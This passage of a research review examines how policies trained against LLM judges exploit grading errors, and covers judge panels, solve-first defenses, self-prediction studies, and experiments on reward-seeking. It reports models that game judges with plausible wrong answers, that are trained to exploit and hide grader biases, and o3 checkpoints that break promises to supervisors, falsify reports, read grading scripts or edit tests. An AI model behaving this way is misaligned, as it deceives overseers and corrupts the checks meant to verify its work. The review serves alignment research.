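The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − *a*. With an initial accuracy of 21 percent, the gap could be at most 79 points, and it reached 73.5. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was 84 percent, and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4.

Models differ in how often they accept their own wrong answers. Acting as both policy and judge, Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers, compared with 65 percent for Qwen3-4B, and training inflated Llama's scores less.

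### Whether the errors fool other judges

To see whether the trained policy had learned errors specific to its own judge, Zhou had four other models grade the same answers. The last column below divides each rise in the share of wrong answers accepted by the share the judge initially rejected. For example, the Qwen3-4B judge initially rejected 34.9 percent of wrong answers, and training cut that share by 25.5 percentage points, a 73 percent reduction.

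| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise as a share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |

The Llama judge fits the hypothesis that unrelated judges resist better, but the Gemma judge does not, even when each is compared with a Qwen judge of similar size. Qwen3-8B lost far more of its room than the Llama judge did, while Qwen3-14B lost less than the Gemma judge did.

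The policy's own judge lost the most, but it was also the only judge the policy had trained against. A policy would probably fool its training judge more than other judges even if none of the judges were related to it.

Zhou also trained the Qwen policy directly against the Llama judge. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy was 40 points, compared with 61 for the self-judge on the same 128 test problems. Much of this difference probably existed before training, because the Llama judge was stricter. Applying the judges' initial error rates from the full test set to these problems gives starting gaps of about 26 points for Llama and 44 for the self-judge. Training would then have widened the gap by about 14 points with Llama and 17 with the self-judge, which is too small to count as a real difference because the Llama result varied by 9 points across three runs.

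In another experiment, Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge. The judge's scores became inflated in three of five runs, where its false-positive rate rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent, or 46 to 61 percent of the possible increase. When a Qwen3-4B judge regraded the answers from two of these runs, its false-positive rate rose from 35 percent to 62 and 64 percent, or 42 and 45 percent of the possible increase. By this measure, with either policy, the false-positive rate rose almost as much for the other family's judge as for the one used in training.

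### Why a panel of three families failed

If the policy had learned to exploit errors that only Qwen models make, judges from other families should have rejected those answers. Zhou tested a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all did. After training, the panel accepted 55 percent of wrong answers in the run shown in the table, only two percentage points fewer than the Llama judge alone accepted in that run. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65 percent on average.

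Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose two judges each accept 90 percent of plausible wrong answers and 10 percent of implausible ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. If half of the policy's wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 50 percent of them. Both accept 41 percent, whereas fully independent judges would both accept 25 percent. If training makes 90 percent of the wrong answers plausible, both accept 73 percent. Zhou proves that the same weakness affects majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection.

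Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent. A policy that must satisfy judges from several model families at once may have to learn to exploit errors that most judges share.

### Judges that solve the problem first

Zhou found that a better defense was to make the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. When Zhou only told the judge to work out the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9 percent. With a Llama judge that solved the problem first, the rate was 3.5 percent.

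Zhou derives a limit for a judge that solves the problem uninfluenced by the policy's answer and accepts only an exact match. Since such a judge must make the policy's mistake to accept it:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong

The Qwen judge solved about 93 percent of the problems, so the limit is about 7 percent. Under the first instruction its figure was 71.9 percent, about ten times the limit, so the policy's answer must have influenced its verdicts.

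The defense also prevented exploitation when used as a training reward. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. The policy's math accuracy stayed about the same.

Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the experiment with the Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048.

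The experiment also gave the judge an unusual advantage over the policy. The same Qwen model was right on 21 percent of problems as a policy that couldn't reason and on 93 percent as a judge that solved them. In ordinary training, the policy would use its full ability, and many of its mistakes would be on problems it also gets wrong as a judge. In *Verification Mirage*, when models answered medical questions about images a second time, without seeing their first answer, they repeated or nearly repeated the original error in 79 percent of cases. At that rate, a model that judges its own answers by first solving the problem again would accept about 79 percent of the wrong ones.

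Coming from the same model or family as the policy may matter more for a judge that solves the problem first than for one that only assesses plausibility, because solving first helps only if the judge doesn't make the policy's mistakes. An unrelated judge helps only if it can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs by Qwen3-1.7B. When the Qwen3-8B judge solved the problem first, the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

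A model's own answers can even serve as the answer key if they are collected before training. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from each untrained policy. If at least 20 matched, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, policies trained this way averaged only 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained with the real answer key. They also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals that a strict judge had taught them to withhold.

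This grader shares everything with the policy, but a persuasive answer can't influence it because the key is already fixed. It still rewards the policy's confident mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B was overconfident on one of the three datasets. Even when 29 of its 32 answers agreed, they were right only half the time. On that dataset, the policy scored 3.4 points lower than it did when trained with the real key.

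### Crossing policies with judges

Measuring the effect of shared origin requires at least two policies and two judges, because judges also differ in quality. Suppose that after training, a Qwen judge accepts 40 percent of a Qwen policy's wrong answers and 30 percent of a Llama policy's. A Llama judge accepts 65 percent of the Qwen policy's and 75 percent of the Llama policy's. The Qwen judge accepts fewer wrong answers from both policies, but the effect of shared origin is the same for both judges: each accepts 10 percentage points more from the policy in its own family.

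*Verification Mirage* tests six models as judges of their own and each other's answers, but the answers are fixed, so no model is trained against a judge. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepted half of other models' comparable mistakes would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own. This is strong evidence that models miss their own errors more often than other models' errors, but it doesn't show whether the effect extends to models from the same family or grows during training.

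Lu and colleagues considered a mild form of optimization, in which a model keeps generating answers until a judge accepts one. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the final answers equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time reaches 73 percent accuracy if its judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, and 82 percent if the judge accepts only 30 percent of wrong ones. For recent reasoning models, which gain little from checking themselves, the expected improvement was larger with judges from other families than with judges from their own family.

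Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* comes closest to a crossed design with training. It trains two small Qwen2.5 policies against Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges on grade-school math. The judges were not given the correct answers and did not reason before giving verdicts. Wang measured how much of each judge's remaining room had been lost, as in the last column of the table above, and averaged this over training steps 101 to 150.

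Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge resisted the half-billion-parameter policy best. It lost 37 percent of its room, compared with 67 percent for Llama and 85 percent for OLMo. This is the opposite of what we would expect from shared origin, but the Qwen judge was also the most accurate. Before training, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Llama and 83 percent for OLMo.

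The three-billion-parameter judges gave a different result. The policy took 39 steps to use up half of the Llama judge's room and 26 steps for the Qwen judge's, although the Llama judge was less accurate. The advantage didn't last, and later in training both judges had lost a little over 80 percent of their room.

Grouping judges by their initial accuracy gives a fairer comparison:

| Policy | Judge | Initial accuracy | Steps until half the room was lost | Room lost by steps 101–150 |
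|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 26 | 82% |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 84% | 44 | 67% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 83% | 25 | 85% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 19 | 98% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 76% | 39 | 83% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 1B | 76% | 19 | 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 70% | 30 | 98% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 70% | 46 | 80% |

In each group, the policy took longer to exploit the Llama judge than the Qwen judge, and the Llama judge lost less. But the OLMo judges, which are just as unrelated to the policy, did no better than the Qwen judges. Zhou's results have the same pattern, with Gemma in place of OLMo. Llama judges may do better because they are unrelated to Qwen policies, or because they are harder for any policy to exploit.

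The study's 12 combinations of policy and judge can't settle this because every policy was a Qwen model. Completing the comparison would require training a Llama policy against the same judges. The 12 combinations do show that the related judge isn't always the easiest to exploit. They also support a link between a judge's initial accuracy and how much room it loses, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The plausible range for that correlation is −0.94 to −0.14, which is probably too narrow because the combinations share policies and judges.

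Some of the errors were specific to particular judges. When a Llama judge regraded wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters, it accepted them only slightly more often than usual. It was more likely to accept wrong answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges. The policies also adapted to unrelated judges. When trained against the Llama judge, many replaced the answer format from their fine-tuning with "The answer is:", a phrase common in Llama's own writing. A policy unrelated to its judge may start out further from what its judge rewards, but training can reduce that difference.

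Yue and Vance's experiments included Qwen and Llama policies. With strict settings, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B caused the most withholding of the four judges for both policies. Under that judge, the Qwen policy withheld 82 percent of the former-state capitals it knew, and the Llama policy withheld 98 percent. The Qwen policy's result therefore isn't evidence of an effect of shared origin. The comparison is also incomplete because none of the judges was a Llama model.

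### Reward models that share the policy's starting point

The main evidence in favor of related graders comes from the reward models in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues used them to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers from the untrained policy. The two columns of scores use different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with each other:

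| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Score after choosing among 16 answers | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (nine models) | Includes the policy's training prompts | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu (two models) | Other prompts only | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | Includes the policy's training prompts | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

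The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the policy's existing answers but the worst for training the policy. In one comparison, the reward models shared the same preference data and training settings and differed only in their starting model. The Llama-based one led to a score of 56.4, and the two Tulu-based ones led to 59.5 and 60.3.

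All of these models share a pretrained base, so a grader from another developer might do better or worse. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

### Better grading or a preference for the familiar

Training against a related grader should improve the policy's real performance if the grader scores the policy's answers more accurately, but it should raise only the reward if the grader merely prefers familiar text.

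The RewardBench 2 result favors better grading as the explanation, because the benchmark scores improved. The Tulu-based reward models weren't better at grading the untrained policy's answers, so their advantage must have appeared as the policy changed. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. This preference can't raise benchmark scores directly, but it might help by keeping the policy close to text that the reward model grades well. The Llama-based reward models may also have failed for a less interesting reason, such as a score scale that didn't suit the training settings. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap, but this was a small change.

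Zhou's results show that a judge can be lenient toward a related model and still guide its training better than an unrelated judge. A judge's usefulness for training depends on how much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones. Before training, this difference was 31 points for the policy's own judge, 27 for Llama and 21 for Gemma, even though the policy's own judge accepted more wrong answers than Llama did. It was 36 and 38 points for the two larger Qwen judges. The related judges were therefore better graders at the start, though this may only be because Qwen3 models are better at math.

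The policy's own judge lost that advantage during training, as its difference fell to 6 points, below Llama's 8. Qwen3-14B kept a difference of 17 points, but the policy hadn't trained against it. A related grader could therefore be the better choice for a small amount of optimization but lose its advantage as training continues.

Grading quality also matters when the judge and the policy come from different developers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a Qwen policy and two OpenAI judges. The judge that allowed far less exploitation agreed with the reference panel on 92 percent of verdicts, compared with 76 to 82 percent for the other.

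### Training recipes that use self-grading

Some recent training methods use the policy as its own grader, partly to save computing power. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), having the policy grade its own answers against rubrics averaging 11 criteria shortens each training step by up to 30 percent. The method relies on a preliminary finding that the model's grading ability doesn't decline during training. That finding is only partly reassuring, because Zhou found that false positives rose sharply even with a frozen copy of the original judge, since the policy's answers had changed.

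*AudioRSI* (2026) adds a self-grading reward to a separate reward for a correct final answer. A copy of the policy compares different lines of reasoning about an audio clip, and each one earns a reward based on its average result in these comparisons. If a correct answer earns 1 point and self-grading adds at most 0.5, a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, which one training reinforces depends only on the policy's own verdicts.

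## Whether a model can predict its grader

A policy can exploit its grader without predicting anything, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A policy that could predict its grader's errors could also write an overrated answer before any reward had reinforced it.

Sharing an origin with the judge might help a policy predict the judge's verdicts, if the policy can use its own opinion of an answer as a stand-in for the judge's. Researchers have mostly studied the abilities involved separately. A model may be able to forecast the verdict it would give if asked to grade an answer. It may also be able to forecast another model's verdict, or to use a forecast during training to decide what to write. To game a grader by prediction, a model must forecast another model's verdict and act on that forecast. Forecasting its own verdict is not enough, because even a judge that starts as an exact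 copy of the policy differs from it after the first update. Some judges can recognize their own text, but that is a separate skill, because it concerns who wrote an answer and not what score the answer will get.

### Predicting one's own behavior

The best-known evidence that models can predict their own behavior comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran each prompt separately to see what the model actually did.

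Without special training, the models did badly. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new datasets. To find out whether a model had information about itself that an observer lacked, they also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior:

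| Model whose behavior was predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More data did not close the gap: GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it.

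The self-predictions also shifted when the model's behavior changed. Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. This could be a drawback for a policy trained against a frozen copy of itself, because its self-predictions would follow its own changing judgment while the judge stayed the same.

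Trained models could not beat simple guessing when asked to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally working out its answer and then reading off the property, which would be feasible only for short answers. A judge's verdict might be predictable this way, since it can be a single word or number, but a judge that reasons at length before its verdict would be harder to simulate.

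One test measured behavior closer to the biases that a policy would need to predict in its grader. The researchers asked whether Llama would switch its answer if a user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted them with 76.5 percent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself on this test.

### Similar models predict each other

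Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself well just because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, without special access to its own workings. No pair of models in Binder and colleagues' study was similar enough to rule this out.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo that differed only in their random seed. They gave each model pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and measured which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Separately, they asked each model which sentence was better English. They then calculated how well one model's stated preferences matched another's probabilities.

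A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version with a different seed or another model in its family. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 lower, and even within one model the correlation never exceeded 0.25. One model's stated preferences matched another's probabilities better when the two models' probabilities were more alike. After the researchers controlled for this similarity, being the same model did not improve the match. An experiment on choosing the next word of a text gave the same result.

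This weakens the case for introspection, because a model with privileged access to itself should predict itself better than its near-twin can. But to game its judge, a policy only needs to predict the judge better than an unrelated policy could, which doesn't require privileged access. The same data suggest that related models do predict each other slightly better. If they do so because they are similar, a policy could use its own judgments to predict any judge similar to it.

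However, the advantage in this study was tiny. If a shared family raised the correlation between a policy's forecasts and its grader's errors by 0.03, the policy would gain only about 0.04 standard deviations of the grader's error, by the earlier formula for choosing among eight drafts. The advantage could be larger with judges, because a judge's verdict is a stated preference and may be easier to predict from another stated preference than sentence probabilities are. Song and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning and acknowledge that larger closed models might show real introspection.

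Research on whether models can introspect is divided. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance at telling whether a text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They were no better at judging their own text than other models'. But in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns representing a concept into the internal activity of Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. This is evidence of some access to internal states, but it falls far short of showing that a model can predict a verdict, especially another model's.

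### Later tests of self-prediction

Most recent studies find little or no advantage for the model itself. The broadest is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, who used nine behavioral tests and 12 models, counting three frontier models twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. The models predicted how often they would misbehave or fail in different situations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each school subject. The researchers compared these predictions with several alternatives:

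| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Average correlation with that behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the same questions | 0.35 |
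| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

The last two rows have an advantage because averaging cancels out noise. But individual models' answers also fitted other models' behavior almost as well as their own, a difference of only 0.02. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at identifying what was particular to their own behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge specific to themselves. If the same is true of grading, a policy would predict its judge's grades from general knowledge of LLM judges, and would predict an unrelated judge's grades about as well as a related one's. It could still do real damage by exploiting grading errors, because judges from different model families share many of them.

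Two other studies support this conclusion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each model, when trained on the other's behavior, predicted it as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could explain a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model could. One pair of models did show an advantage in modeling their own behavior on one task, but general ability seemed to matter at least as much.

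*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. It tested whether models' explanations of their own answers helped a separate model predict what they would do next. In every family tested, a model's own explanations helped more than those by models from other families, even stronger ones. The study didn't include explanations by other models from the same family, so the result could reflect either a model's privileged access to itself or just similarity between models in the same family. The second possibility would matter more for a policy and a related judge.

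### Forecasting a judge's score

Few studies ask a model to predict a grader. The closest is *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), whose goal was for small models to hand difficult questions to larger ones. Before answering a question, eleven models predicted whether a judge would rate their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, received a reference answer where the dataset had one.

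Larger models, particularly those that reason, often predicted their grades fairly well, while small models typically did no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning on past grades raised accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but by only 7 points for one with eight billion. Much of this improvement may come from learning which grade is most common, since small models improved most and their grades varied least.

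A policy can also predict a judge's scores without predicting its errors. Suppose a policy writes 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. If the policy could identify only which of its answers were right, and predicted that the judge would accept exactly those, it would forecast 82 of the 100 verdicts correctly. But it couldn't identify the 12 wrong answers the judge would accept, which it would need to do to exploit the judge. Ashley and colleagues measured only how accurately the score was forecast.

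They also didn't compare related models with unrelated ones, although their models included several from the judge's family and the judge itself. One result suggests that a shared origin doesn't guarantee good forecasts. On medical questions, Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the judge, predicted its grades far better when the researchers told it what grade it usually received on each dataset. This information should have added little if the model could already predict its grades by using its own judgment. But it had to predict before writing its answer, which is harder than judging a finished draft.

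### Acting on knowledge about a grader

A model's accurate prediction of its grader is harmless if the model doesn't act on it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model would act on general knowledge about its graders in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and marking down answers that advise users to see a doctor. They then continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, such as news articles and research abstracts, that described these errors as fact.

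With the documents alone, the model knew about the errors but exploited them about as often as before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those errors. They removed examples in which any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting those five.

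After this training, the model also exploited the five held-out errors much more often. It even exploited errors it learned about only from its prompt. When one of several news articles in the prompt reported that reward models favor code blocks, the model sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer to a question about a different article. It did this less often when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians, so it was not just copying any preference it read about.

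Learning 47 separate habits would not explain these behaviors. Models trained the same way but without the synthetic documents exploited the held-out errors far less. The model must therefore have combined information from the documents with a tendency, learned in training, to do what reward models score highly.

The researchers created almost all the conditions that made this possible. They gave the model knowledge about the grader in documents written for that purpose, made the errors easy to describe and exploit, and rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them. They also trained it to hide this behavior so that other teams could practice uncovering it. The experiment shows that a model can use knowledge about its grader, but not that it would acquire that knowledge without help.

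It also isn't evidence that sharing an origin with the grader helps a model predict it, because the model learned about its graders from documents that any model could read. Real pretraining data contains plenty of published research on the biases of AI graders, which is equally available to models from every family.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the errors than the other. The model again exploited held-out errors more often. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well. Training on comparisons between answers may therefore teach a model more about pleasing its grader than training on high-scoring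 answers alone, though this evidence comes from a single model.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their model to exploit errors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces a similar tendency. They studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

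The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents about what graders and users prefer. The documents for one copy described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer the opposite. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. The difference in behavior between the copies shows how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only that graders like a style might reasonably infer that users like it too.

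The styles were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earliest one did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how much the checkpoints sided with each changed much less over training. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

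Højmark and colleagues then used documents in which either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
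|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. It became honest when they said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the company's leaders preferred a finished task. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

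The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained versions of two models on coding tasks where they could earn the reward by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. This supports the concern that divergent episodes strengthen training gaming and not just particular tricks. But the comparison didn't include a version given the same amount of training with a sound grader, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general.

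The o3 results come from one training run, and later checkpoints might recall the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations for the trend and found that none accounted for it. A larger limitation here is that the researchers again supplied the beliefs, so they measured whether behavior followed a belief about the grader, not whether the model's own beliefs about its real grader were accurate.

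Models seem to form such beliefs without help. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30 percent of transcripts. Some checkpoints also looked for the grading script and read it. A model can learn what a grader checks by reading its script, even if the model doesn't resemble the grader. This would help less against an LLM judge, since a judge's instructions don't list its errors.

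### The missing experiment

These studies support separate parts of the hypothesis. Similar models may predict each other slightly better, and some models act on their predictions of what a grader rewards. No published study appears to have tested how well policies predict the errors of related and unrelated graders and then trained those policies against the same graders.

Such an experiment would need policies and judges from at least two families, preferably three, and would pair every policy with every judge. Before training, each policy would read a set of wrong answers and predict which ones each judge would accept. Using only wrong answers would keep a policy from scoring well just by recognizing good work. The questions should be about the judge, not the policy itself, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe themselves too favorably.

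Each policy would then train against each judge. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exploitation would suit this stage. Every ten steps, they measured the share of the policy's outputs that matched a known pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They dated the start of exploitation to the first test where this share was at least 5 percentage points above its initial level, provided it was still that high at the next test.

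The main analysis would compare how well a policy forecast a judge's errors with how soon it exploited them, controlling for exposure. If training only reinforces what a policy already writes, exposure should predict how soon it exploits an error, and forecasting skill should not improve that prediction. Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited none of the patterns when they had not first taught it to write them. A policy that could predict that its judge would accept those patterns might have started writing them without being taught, so early exploitation of a pattern with almost no exposure would be good evidence of forecasting.

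A stronger version would change forecasting skill directly. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a policy to predict the judge it will face and another to predict a different judge, then train both against the first judge. This fine-tuning can also change what a policy writes, so they would have to measure exposure again before training against the judge. If the first copy exploited the judge sooner at equal exposure, forecasting would be the likely cause. If related policies exploited their judges sooner but forecast them no better, the cause would more likely be habits and mistakes that the policies share with their judges.

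## AI feedback compared with human feedback

To compare human and AI feedback fairly, researchers would train identical copies of one policy on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and amount of optimization. One copy would learn from people's feedback and another from a language model's. At several points in training, researchers would score both copies on a measure that depends on neither source, such as accuracy against correct answers that the graders never see. They could also count how often each grader ranks a wrong answer above a right one from the same policy. A third copy, trained on feedback from another model family, would help separate the effect of the grader and policy sharing an origin from the effect of using AI feedback at all.

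No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. The two that come closest both lack an independent measure of quality.

### Who judged AlpacaFarm's policies

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA policy on preferences from three sources: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a simulated pool of 13 annotators built from several models and prompts. They randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated pool's labels to imitate human inconsistency. They then fitted a reward model to each set of preferences and optimized the policy against it. With preferences from either the crowdworkers or the simulated pool, the policy's win rate rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The win rate didn't fall with preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt.

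This comparison seems to favor AI feedback, but the same GPT-4 prompt labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so any bias it had, such as a preference for long answers, counted as quality. The human curve has the same weakness because crowdworkers, who also preferred longer answers, provided both the labels and the judgments. A bias they held throughout could not lower the win rate, so the fall in the human curve probably reflects errors that the reward model added while learning from their labels.

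Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels made the reward model worse. A human label differed from the majority of three others about 35 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the GPT-4 prompt. Randomly flipping labels seemed to produce overoptimization even without the pool of 13 annotators.

Random mistakes in labels can become a predictable error once a reward model learns from them. Suppose a feature has no effect on quality, and people choose the answer that has it half the time. In a sample of 100 pairs, the observed share will typically miss 50 percent by 5 percentage points. A reward model fitted to a share of 55 percent would add 0.20 to the score of every later answer with the feature. With 10,000 pairs, the typical miss is half a percentage point, and the bonus is only 0.02. If a labeler truly favors the feature 55 percent of the time, the bonus would be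 0.20 however many pairs it labeled.

The researchers also had people judge some of the trained policies against an older OpenAI model:

| Source of the training preferences | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |
| None (the policy before this training) | 44% |

By this measure, human feedback beat the best AI feedback by five points. But the human evaluators may have shared the crowdworkers' tastes, which would favor the policy trained on human labels. They also judged only one checkpoint of the policy trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the study doesn't show whether people would have rated that policy lower after more training while GPT-4 kept rating it highly.

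### RLAIF and RLHF with human evaluators

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained small policies from Google's PaLM 2 family on either human preferences or labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. They used the same procedure for both and had people evaluate the results:

| Measure | Starting policy | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting policy's | – | 73% | 71% |
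| Helpful answer preferred to the starting policy's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators directly compared policies trained on AI and human feedback, they chose the AI-feedback policy 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. *Direct Advantage Regression* describes the finding as a preference for RLAIF, but only the harmlessness ratings support that.

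Feedback from a less accurate labeler worked almost as well. The large PaLM 2 labeler matched human preferences on 78 percent of summary pairs, and a labeler the size of the policy matched them on 63 percent. People still preferred summaries from the policy trained with the smaller labeler over the starting policy's summaries 68 percent of the time. The rate for the larger labeler was 71 percent, which was not significantly higher. Many of the small labeler's extra mistakes may have been close to random, since Lee and colleagues reduced its strong position bias by averaging its preferences over both orders of each pair.

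In the helpful dialogue experiment, an exact copy of the starting policy also graded answers directly during training. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 66 percent of the time. A model can therefore learn from its own grades to give answers people prefer, at least over a limited amount of training.

The two kinds of feedback can produce equal win rates but different numbers of divergent episodes. If one policy invented facts on some prompts and the other wrote badly on as many others, evaluators would still split evenly. Lee and colleagues saw hints of this in the summaries. The policy trained on human feedback sometimes added plausible details that weren't in the original post, such as the writer's age. The policy trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question the writer had never asked.

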